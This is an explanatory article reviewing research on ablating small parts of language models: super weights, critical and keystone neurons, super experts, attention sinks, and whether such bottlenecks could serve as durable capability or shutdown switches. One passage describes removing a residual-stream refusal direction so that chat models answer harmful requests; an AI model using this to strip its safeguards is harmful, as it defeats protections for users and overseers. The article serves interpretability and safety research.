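# Disabling an Ability of a Neural Network by Removing a Small Part of It

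## What it means for a small part to carry an ability

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple numerical units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by gradually adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Researchers can change those numbers directly after training. Disabling a very small part of the network sometimes harms one ability, such as reasoning about physical objects, much more than others, and sometimes leaves a language model unable to write a sentence. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers use damage to a brain region as evidence of what that region does. If a small part of a model carries a dangerous ability, a developer might be able to turn that ability off by removing the part.

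A *bottleneck* is a small set of components without which an ability fails. For a long time, researchers expected neural networks not to have bottlenecks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how early experimenters disabled units at random and saw performance decline gradually, a pattern known as graceful degradation. The usual explanation is that a network represents a concept as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, so no small part should be indispensable. A bottleneck is therefore an exception, and a lower score after deleting some components is not enough to establish one.

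### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through some dozens of layers. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the stream after any layer is therefore a plain sum:

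stream = starting vector + everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far

Because the network sums the contributions of its parts, an experimenter can leave one out and still run the rest. The later layers then receive an altered residual stream, so the effect on the final output includes any resulting changes in what those layers compute.

An *attention head* moves information from one token to another, and each layer has several heads side by side. A *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, then works on each token separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, for example, how an MLP can combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the single concept of the Golden Gate Bridge once attention has brought them together at one token. The MLP expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, puts each through a simple nonlinear function,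 and compresses the result. Each entry of the longer list is a *neuron*. Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace a layer's single MLP with a *mixture of experts*, which consists of many separate MLPs (the *experts*) and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. *Component* means any of these parts, from a whole layer down to a single weight.

The size of a "small part" depends a good deal on the unit being counted. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, worked mainly with five language models of roughly two to four billion parameters. These models had between 234 and 1,188 components when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the units were MLP neurons. The second count is much larger because each MLP contains thousands of neurons.

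*Weights* are the numbers adjusted during training and stored in the model file, and they stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, such as the values in the residual stream. An experimenter can change either. Forcing a neuron's activation to zero on every input has exactly the same effect as setting to zero the weights that carry its output onward, so editing the file is an easy way to make some run-time interventions permanent. Anyone who has the file can also reverse the edit or train the model further.

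Later training can change the weights again. *Fine-tuning* is further training on additional data, to adapt a model to a task or make it more useful. In *adversarial training*, developers construct inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them. (Both definitions follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).) *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts real text, and is a common gauge of its overall performance. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. A sharp rise in perplexity after a deletion is a sign of general damage.

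### Neurons, directions and sparse features

Most neurons do not stand for a single thing, and many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have more than enough neurons. Whatever the cause, deleting a neuron to remove one concept tends to disturb others.

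A *direction* is an alternative unit. Picture the residual stream at one token as a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and how far the point lies along it can encode a property, say whether the text is in French. To remove a direction *d* of length one from an activation *h*, the experimenter computes

*h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

which takes out the part of *h* that lies along *d* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. A neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis of the MLP's inner list. In the residual stream no operation singles out individual axes, so a meaningful direction there can point anywhere, and someone has to find it.

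Researchers can search for such directions without naming the concepts in advance by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network, on the activations of the model under study. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the total size of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each entry has its own direction, called a *sparse feature*, and the rebuilt vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry. A feature's entry is nonzero on few inputs, so a person can often see what those inputs have in common. The rebuilding is only approximate, so removing features can't remove anything the autoencoder fails to capture.

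### What to put in the gap

To *ablate* a component is to remove its contribution by replacing it with another value. The choice of that value determines what the experiment tests.

*Zero ablation* sets a component's contribution to zero, which is the closest match to deleting the component. But if a component normally outputs values around five, the later layers have adapted to those values and may never have received a zero in training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) makes this point about networks trained without randomly dropping layers. Some of the damage may then come from the unfamiliar value, not from the loss of what the component computed.

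*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over many inputs, which measures what the component contributes beyond that average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, observe that this deletes only the information that varies from input to input and preserves whatever is constant. This helps to isolate a narrow task from more general processing, such as that of grammar. However, a component that adds the same essential vector every time looks useless under mean ablation, even though deleting it could severely damage the model's performance.

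*Counterfactual ablation* replaces a component's activation with one from a run of the same model on a different input, to test whether the component carries the difference between the two inputs. Millière and Buckner use the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". If inserting a component's activation from the France run into the Germany run makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The result depends on which inputs are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that comparing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden will reveal components that distinguish the two, but not those that respond equally to any political leader.

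The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little in practice. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with mean values and reached the same conclusions. But deleting part of a model is a zero ablation, and a counterfactual result alone does not establish what the deletion would do.

### Competence, gate and readable output

A model's score can fall because it has lost a skill, because it still has the skill but no longer shows it, or because it has stopped producing any sensible output.

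A *competence* is the ability to do a whole class of tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect. When they ablated the neurons selected for physical reasoning, the models still wrote well-formed sentences but drew wrong conclusions, so the damage was to their reasoning. Ablating the neurons for one such task cut accuracy on the other physical-reasoning tasks by 16.0% on average, which weakened the competence without abolishing it.

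A *gate* controls whether a behaviour appears but does not hold the knowledge or skill behind it. Refusal is the standard example. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream of chat models that makes them more or less likely to decline harmful requests. Removing this direction makes a model more likely to answer, but the direction contains none of the answer, which the model could already have given. Similarly, closing a gate hides an ability that the model still fully has. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only place where the model represents refusal.

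Some components are needed for everything a model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that removing a small set of "keystone" neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, makes the model collapse completely. The collapsed model would fail an arithmetic test too, but that wouldn't show that the keystone neurons do arithmetic. To distinguish the loss of one ability from a general collapse, an experimenter also has to check perplexity on ordinary text or read what the model writes.

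### Completeness, selectivity and durability

*Completeness* is how far an ablation lowers the target ability towards chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn:

completeness = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

Suppose a model scores 85% on a test before an ablation and 53% after it. If every question has two possible answers, chance is 50%, so the model has lost 32 of its 35 points above chance, or 91%, and is now close to guessing. If every question has four possible answers, chance is 25%, so the model has lost 32 of its 60 points above chance, or 53%, and keeps nearly half of them.

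Raw percentages do not show this, and neither do some published measures. Barez and colleagues propose a "necessity score", which is one minus the ratio of the score after removal to the score before. It gives 38% in both cases because it does not account for chance. (They use "completeness" differently, to mean the share of a behaviour that a set of identified components accounts for.) When a model has to write out its answer, chance is close to zero and the two formulas nearly agree. A completeness well above 100% is a warning sign, since the model is then doing worse than guessing, often because it no longer gives a usable answer.

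*Selectivity* is how much more an ablation harms the target ability than other abilities. It can be high even when completeness is low. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, ablating the neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% on average and affected tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The ablation was very selective, but the models kept most of their performance on the language tasks.

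Li and Subramani measure something close to selectivity with a "specificity gap", which is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own components minus the average loss from ablating components chosen for other tasks. For sets of whole heads and MLPs, the gap was 0.7 points with one method of choosing the components and 5.4 with another. For sets of neurons, the same two methods gave gaps of 29.4 and 26.8. Whole heads and MLPs served many tasks at once, so ablating them hurt unrelated tasks about as much as the intended one.

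Any measure of selectivity also depends on the tests used. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this by simulating the processor of an early Atari console, which engineers understand fully. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but those transistors are not specific to that game. They do simple jobs such as adding, and when only three games are tested, a part that many programs need can seem to serve just one.

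*Durability* is how well a removal survives later training, editing or unusual inputs. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that unlearning should ideally suppress the unwanted behaviour even under deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar settings such as a foreign language, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. It added that methods often fell short of this. Durability needs its own experiments because an ability can return after a little more training even when the ablation scored perfectly on completeness and selectivity.

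A *capability switch* is a bottleneck that someone uses deliberately to turn off a model or one of its abilities. It needs completeness, selectivity and durability. Without completeness, the ability still partly works. Without selectivity, the removal also ruins the parts of the model that the developer wanted to keep. Without durability, anyone who has the model file can reverse the removal, perhaps with an afternoon of retraining, so it only delays them. If the aim is to stop the whole model, selectivity is easy to satisfy because every ability is a target, but completeness and durability are just as hard to achieve.

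### Why removing parts one at a time misleads

A network has *redundancy* when several of its components can each support the same ability. For example, a network that scores 90% on a four-answer test might have two components, A and B, that can each supply the answer, either of which is enough for the rest of the network. Removing only A lowers the score to 88%, and so does removing only B. Judged individually, each has a completeness of about 3%, so an experimenter would rule out both. Removing A and B together lowers the score to 26%, a completeness of 98%. Real networks can also compensate within a single run, when later components partly make up for a missing earlier one.

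*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real counterpart in 54 lesions, most of them sets of two or more attention heads whose joint removal impairs a model's language. The researchers removed a whole set, then restored the normal output of one head at a time. In the median lesion, 83% of the heads could each undo the impairment when restored alone. A search that removed all but one head of a set would therefore usually have found no impairment.

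Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found the same in image classifiers that combine attention with another kind of layer. Ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on model size. Ablating all blocks of one type together lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from ablating each one separately.

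Testing every combination is rarely possible. A model with 1,188 heads and MLPs has about 705,000 pairs, and one with 350,208 neurons has about 61 billion pairs and far more sets of three. Han and colleagues, like Li and Subramani, therefore used gradients to estimate the importance of all components at once, then ablated the top-ranked ones as a group. Ablating the group tests joint removal directly. The ranking is weaker evidence because it approximates the effect of changing each component alone, so it can miss A and B for the same reason that single ablations do.

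If removing single components doesn't disable an ability, that is only weak evidence against a bottleneck, because the bottleneck may consist of several components. Finding one component whose removal disables the ability is more informative, provided that the loss comes from removing that particular component and not from damaging the network in general.

### Random controls

Removing any part of a network may hurt its performance, so the standard control is to also remove randomly chosen components, matched in number and type to the suspected ones, and count only the difference between the two effects.

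*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total in its model, as important for grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), deleting 3.8 million targeted attention weights from a small Google model cut the average length of its replies to about a tenth of the original. Random deletions of the same size left it almost unchanged.

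Randomly chosen control components should match the suspected ones in type as well as number. In Llama-3.2-3B, whole MLPs make up only about 4% of the components Li and Subramani counted, but up to 41% of the sets they found important for a task. Components drawn without regard to type would nearly all be attention heads, so the comparison would partly measure the difference between removing an MLP and removing a head, which is large for any task. Li and Subramani drew controls with the same mix of types and found that, for one task, Boolean logic, removing the suspected components did little more harm than removing the random ones.

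A stricter control also matches the size of the disturbance. Kousar and Zia took the change that each ablation made to the residual stream and shuffled it across the stream's entries, which kept its size and location but destroyed its content. In the smallest of the classifiers, the shuffled change did almost exactly as much damage as the real one, with an average difference across blocks between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. The damage from ablating a block therefore mostly reflected how sensitive the network was to disturbance at that location, rather than what the block contributed. The same test on DeiT-Small, an image model that uses attention alone, found real ablations worse than shuffled ones by up to 4.2 points, so the control can detect content where it matters. Results from language models can also pass a size-matched control. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification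 in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting random neurons by the same relative amount as the neurons selected for a particular language produced about 1% of the effect.

Even this does not rule out general damage from the targeted removal itself. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that deleting a core set of parameters made a language model worse at predicting human brain activity. But the deletion also greatly increased perplexity, so part of this decline may have occurred because the model became worse at everything. The paper used a random control but notes that it lacks another, a comparison with a model from which other parameters are removed until general language modelling has deteriorated by the same amount.

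## Tiny sets of weights and neurons whose loss breaks the whole model

The smallest bottlenecks that researchers have found in language models consist of a single weight or a handful of neurons. Removing one of these bottlenecks can leave the model unable to write sensible text about anything, instead of disabling only one ability.

Researchers saw signs of such extreme dependence before today's language models existed. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou introduced Neuron Shapley, a method that scores each unit of a network by its average contribution across many combinations of the other units. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier, destroyed its accuracy. A filter is a unit that responds to one visual pattern anywhere in the image. A year later, Kovaleva and colleagues found "outlier dimensions" in BERT, an early language model from Google. These are a few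 entries in the layers' outputs where unusually large weights cause abnormal spikes, and disabling them made the model clearly worse at language tasks. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described *massive activations* in larger models. These are a few values in the residual stream that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. They appear at the same position whatever the text and barely change from layer to layer.

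### A single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to individual weights, which they call *super weights*. In the models they studied, the MLP ends with a *down-projection*, a matrix *W* that compresses the MLP's long inner list *x* back to the size of the residual stream. Each entry of the output is a sum over the inner list:

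yⱼ = Wⱼ₁x₁ + Wⱼ₂x₂ + Wⱼ₃x₃ + …

Each output yⱼ is a sum of terms Wⱼₖxₖ, and normally thousands of them each contribute a little. But if one inner value xₖ and the weight Wⱼₖ that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product is much larger than the sum of the other terms, and yⱼ ≈ Wⱼₖxₖ.

This makes a super weight easy to find. The experimenter runs a single prompt, records the largest input and output values of the down-projection in every layer, and looks for a layer where both spike. In Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, that happens in the third layer. The position of the spike in the input gives *k*, the position in the output gives *j*, and together they identify one weight. The experimenter sets that weight to zero and repeats the search until the spikes have mostly gone. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have one to three super weights, but Microsoft's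 Phi-3-mini has six.

Setting that one weight to zero, out of about seven billion, raised Llama-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model, lowered the average only to 69.2%. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word is "the", at 9.0%. The deletion generally moves probability away from meaningful words and towards commas, full stops and words like "the".

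Yu and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as guessing, which is nearly right. Guessing would average about 29% on these seven tests, so completeness is about 84%. The loss varies greatly between tests. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. On ARC-Easy, a school science quiz with four options per question, it fell from 75.3% to 39.6%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

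Yu and colleagues also tested how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation by zeroing the super weight but restoring the activation at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven published test scores match the original model's to two decimal places even though perplexity is still 721. This looks like a copying error, and the recovery on the other five tests is about 31%. Either way, the massive activation explains only part of what the super weight does. The weight also acts on every other token, and restoring one activation does not replace those contributions.

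### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models for which super-weight coordinates were already available. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. Accuracy on ARC-Easy did not fall to match in every case:

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before → after | ARC-Easy before → after | Completeness on ARC-Easy |
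|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 94% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 27% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 100% |

OLMo-7B, an open research model, is an exception because it still answers most of the science questions correctly despite a perplexity of 42,024. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so this perplexity means that it predicts the next token hardly better than a random draw from the whole vocabulary. The scoring probably explains the correct answers. The experimenters compute the model's perplexity on each of the four answers and count the lowest as its choice, so the model does not have to write anything. Damage can make all four answers very improbable without changing their order.

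For five other models, Subramanian and colleagues had no published coordinates, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections instead. This had no effect. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 66.3% on ARC-Easy before and after. They take this as evidence that not every language model depends on super weights. But a search by size can miss a super weight, because it need not be the largest weight in the model, as the control with 7,000 larger and smaller outliers in Llama-7B showed.

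At least one of the five models has super weights. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched Llama-3.2-1B for activation spikes and found four super weights in its second layer. Zeroing all four made the model's output repetitive and uninformative. No one can say whether the other four models have super weights until they are searched the same way.

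The replication strengthens the original work on one point. Yu and colleagues located super weights from a single prompt, so their results might have depended on that prompt. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time. The positions also seem to stay the same after ordinary further training, since Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as in the original models.

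### Critical neurons

Searching only for spikes in one matrix could miss other bottlenecks. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a more general method on 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They fed each model one 30-token sentence from Wikipedia, then fed it the same sentence 100 more times with random noise added to the token vectors. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average, largest first. They then set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the sentence had risen at least tenfold.

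The resulting sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons, mostly in down-projections and in layers near the beginning or end of the network. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, removing just three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. The paper counts more than 1.1 billion neurons in the model. Counting only the entries in the MLPs' inner lists would give a few million, which makes three a larger fraction of the total, though still a tiny one.

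Removing three neurons from Google's Gemma-7B caused the largest rise in perplexity, from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. The abstract attributes a rise of this size to the 72-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show it only for Gemma. Guessing at random from Gemma's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 256,000. A perplexity far above that means the damaged model confidently predicts wrong tokens, and further increases don't indicate that it has lost more knowledge.

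Removing a whole critical set of neurons does far more damage than removing only part of it. Qin and colleagues tested removing every subset of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose normal perplexity is 17.9. Removing any one neuron raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to almost 1.6 million. The same pattern appeared in the three-billion-parameter version, where removing the worst set of three gave a perplexity of 30 and removing the full set gave 387,000.

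Su and colleagues found the same number of super weights, four, in the base version of the smaller model. The two searches may have found the same bottleneck, although neither paper compares them. If so, its size depends on whether one counts weights or neurons. All four super weights multiply the same entry of the MLP's inner list, so zeroing that one neuron would remove all their contributions.

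Some of Qin and colleagues' results suggest exceptions to their claim that the sudden collapse is universal. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they had to remove 45 neurons to raise perplexity from 7.4 to 101. When they required a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one, they found no set within the top 1,000 neurons that was sufficient. A better ranking might reveal one, but on this evidence the model declines gradually as it loses its top-ranked neurons.

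### Keystone neurons

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* tested each model on four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. The researchers selected the neurons that were among the most active in their layer and matrix on all four prompts, then zeroed growing fractions of them until the model failed. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including the matrices inside attention heads.

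Zeroing 30 specific neurons out of 1,245,184 was enough to break Llama-3.1-8B. Its perplexity on web text rose from 9.7 to 1,939, and its scores fell to zero on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. Zeroing 30 random neurons lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 62.7% to 60.4%. Across models, these sets range from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

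The researchers ran stricter controls on the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 90 keystone neurons:

- When they zeroed the same number of neurons with large weights, MMLU fell only from 71.3% to 67.6%.
- When they zeroed random neurons in increasing numbers, all four scores reached zero only after the loss of 144,064 neurons, about a tenth of the model.
- When they replaced each keystone neuron with another neuron from the same layer and matrix, all four scores were zero.
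- When they fixed the activation of each keystone neuron at its average over a response, or at its value for the first generated token, all four scores were again zero.

In the last control, the later layers received a typical value instead of zero and still failed, so the unfamiliar zero probably did not cause the collapse. However, massive activations occur at particular positions, usually the first token of the input. The model could still have failed because it needed a large value at one such position, which an average over the generated tokens would not reproduce.

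The search also finds mostly the same keystone neurons when the questions in the prompts change. The researchers repeated it with five sets of prompts that had no questions in common. On average, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 74% to 97%, depending on the model, and by 87% in Llama-3.1-8B. However, all five sets of prompts covered the same four kinds of task and gave the same formatting instructions. Every multiple-choice prompt, for instance, required the response to end with a fixed line giving the letter of the answer. The test is therefore weaker evidence that other kinds of request would lead to the same neurons.

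### What a score of zero means

The results for Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, are harder to interpret because zeroing 126 keystone neurons reduced its MMLU score from 82.1% to exactly 0 but raised its perplexity on web text only from 15.74 to 19.53. The damaged model probably kept some capabilities, although the paper treats this as the loss of all of them. It predicts web text better than the intact Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, which has a perplexity of 29.97 and still scores 53% on MMLU.

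Random guessing on a test with four options per question would score about 25%, so a score of zero, which puts completeness at 144%, suggests that the model's output failed rather than that its knowledge was lost. To name a letter every time and still miss thousands of questions in a row, the model would have to avoid the right answer systematically, which it could do only if it could still identify the right answer. Far more likely, it produced no answer that the scoring program could recognise.

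Removing part of a model can affect its perplexity and its written answers differently, because the two are measured under different conditions. To measure perplexity, the experimenter supplies the correct text up to each token, and the model predicts only the next one. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so one bad token can lead to another. A model that is only slightly worse at each step can still fall into a loop or never reach the answer line. Long answers are the most vulnerable to this. Zeroing even 126 random neurons cut Qwen3-8B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 94.2% to 63.8%, while its MMLU score stayed the same.

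The paper reports no examples of what the damaged Qwen3-8B wrote, so exactly how the model failed remains uncertain. The scoring in Qin and colleagues' study leaves the same uncertainty. On a harder version of MMLU, they accepted only answers phrased in one exact way, and on several other tests they counted repetitive or incoherent responses as failures. All three large models they tested this way scored zero on everything. These models had clearly collapsed in general, since two of them answered every sample question with a string of backslashes and the third with garbled symbols, but the zeros do not show how much knowledge was left.

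### Super experts

Su and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of loss, because they used both kinds of test on the same damaged model. They searched mixture-of-experts models for *super experts*, their term for experts whose down-projections create massive activations. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has ten among 15,677. To remove an expert, they skipped its contribution whenever the router selected it.

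Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9. When the model answered directly, its MMLU score fell from 77.8% to 56.0%, still far above guessing. When it had to reason at length before answering, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 1.4%. The transcripts show that this score fell because the model repeated itself on nearly every problem until it reached the maximum length. Removing three random experts from the same layers left both scores practically unchanged.

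DeepSeek-R1 resembles the puzzling case of Qwen3-8B. Without its ten super experts, its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its MATH-500 score fell from 97.6% to 4.0% and it solved no problems from a harder mathematics competition. It scored 5.1% on a four-option science test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and its output again looped. Perplexity can therefore rise modestly even when a model almost always fails to write an answer, so failed output is the best available explanation for Qwen3-8B's results as well.

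In a small experiment at the company Ceramic AI, described in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) made Qwen3-30B-A3B's chat output incoherent by zeroing only one weight in each of the three super experts. The model still scored above chance on a sample of 570 MMLU questions when Wesel compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so some of its knowledge had survived. Three other mixture-of-experts models still wrote coherently after Wesel zeroed the weights behind their activation spikes.

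Newer work confirms that some models have no super experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) applied Su and colleagues' search to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Moonlight and OLMoE, and found super experts only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A looser criterion flagged one candidate in OLMoE, but removing it changed average accuracy on nine tasks by a statistically insignificant 0.17 points.

Even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the damage depended heavily on the experiment. Both studies identified the same two experts. Su and colleagues found that removing them lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.3 points. In the newer study, the score fell by only 2.5 points, though average accuracy over all nine tasks fell by 8.9. The newer study routed tokens away from the two experts, whereas Su and colleagues skipped the experts' contributions. This may explain part of the gap, since a substitute expert can partly compensate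 for a removed one.

### Attention sinks

Su and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why mixture-of-experts models depend so heavily on a few numbers, and parts of it apply to other transformers. An attention head has to distribute 100% of its attention over the tokens available to it, but for many inputs it has no useful information to move. It can place nearly all its attention on a token that contributes very little, so that its output is close to zero. This token is usually the first one in the text, and researchers call it an *attention sink*.

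The sink depends on the massive activation. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the routers send the first token to the super experts with unusually high scores. Outlier weights in these experts' down-projections then produce a massive activation in the token's vector, which stays in the residual stream through nearly all later layers. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size, so one enormous entry shrinks all the others. The first token then has little content to pass on, but its direction still attracts attention from other tokens. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the attention on the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. Heads that would normally stay idle then presumably added unwanted information from other tokens.

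An experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this account. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, setting seven critical neurons to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million. Halving their activations raised it only to 6.1, and reversing their sign only to 25.8. The model apparently depends on a large value at the right place, and much less on its sign. If the neurons carried detailed information, reversing their sign should have done about as much damage as setting them to zero. Qin and colleagues suggest a link to attention sinks but did not test it.

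Researchers disagree about what fails next. Su and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.2-1B and found that the features most closely tied to its super weights respond to the end-of-text marker. They infer that damaged models repeat themselves because the damage impairs their ability to stop. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, Wesel found that removing the super weights made the model more likely to end its message, and at normal settings it often did so immediately. Wesel had to make the choice of tokens much more random to get any text to inspect. Failure to stop may therefore be one of several symptoms that vary with the model and the settings.

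If attention sinks explain the bottleneck, developers could train models without it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes Softpick, a change to the attention formula that lets a head attend to nothing. Softpick eliminates both attention sinks and massive activations without making the model less capable. The Chinese company Meituan instead trained its mixture-of-experts model, LongCat-Flash, with a penalty that suppresses them. Nobody in these studies has checked whether such models have another tiny bottleneck. Still, the dependence on super weights and super experts looks like a by-product of a common design, and a future model may lack it.

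### Whole layers

Removing an entire layer from the middle of a language model usually does much less damage than removing one super weight, even though a layer of Llama-7B contains about 200 million weights. In 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several models, without retraining. The models still made between 72% and 95% of their original top predictions. The changes did the most harm in the earliest and last layers and the least in the middle ones.

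In the same year, Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers and then briefly retrained the models. In some models, they could delete up to half of the layers before accuracy on question-answering tests fell substantially. The network could therefore do without those layers on these tests, but the retraining may have compensated for removing them, so they were not necessarily unused beforehand.

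The contrast makes sense because the residual stream is a sum, so deleting a middle layer removes only one of dozens of contributions. A super weight, however, sits in an early layer and creates a massive activation that affects almost every later layer. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor guide to the likely damage. Deleting the early layer that holds the super weight would also remove the massive activation, which is consistent with the greater sensitivity of early layers.

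### How complete and selective the damage is

Removing a super weight or super expert can destroy almost all of a model's ability by one test and little of it by another. When three experts are removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the completeness of the loss is 6% on ARC-Easy, 41% on MMLU, 53% on a set of school mathematics problems and 98% on MATH-500. Tests that compare the probabilities of given answers generally show much less damage than tests that require long written solutions.

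This also makes selectivity easy to misread. Taken alone, the scores support Su and colleagues' conclusion that super experts matter particularly for mathematical reasoning, but the mathematics tests were also the ones that required the model to write out its work. In reasoning mode, the model failed just as badly at programming, where its score fell from 43.9% to zero. A general failure to produce long text could explain both results, without any special role for the experts in mathematics. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the damaged model mathematics questions with fixed answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers, then ask it for long written answers on other subjects.

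For most models, there is strong evidence that removing critical or keystone neurons causes general collapse, but no comparable evidence of how much knowledge survives. Neither study scored the same questions both by the model's written answers and by the probabilities it gave the answer options. A difference between the two scores would matter for a shutdown switch, because someone with the model file can read the probabilities even when the model writes only backslashes.

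## Removing one ability while leaving the others

Removing a super weight or a set of keystone neurons damages almost everything a model does. To remove only one ability, a developer would need components that matter a lot for that ability and very little for anything else. Researchers have found components that partly fit this description for grammar, several kinds of reasoning, school mathematics and finding facts in a long text. Removing them usually weakens the ability without eliminating it, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what the experimenter replaces the components with.

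### Double dissociation

Removing part of a network can harm one task and spare another even when both depend on the same components, if the first task is easier to disrupt. For example, writing a long answer is easier to disrupt than answering a multiple-choice question.

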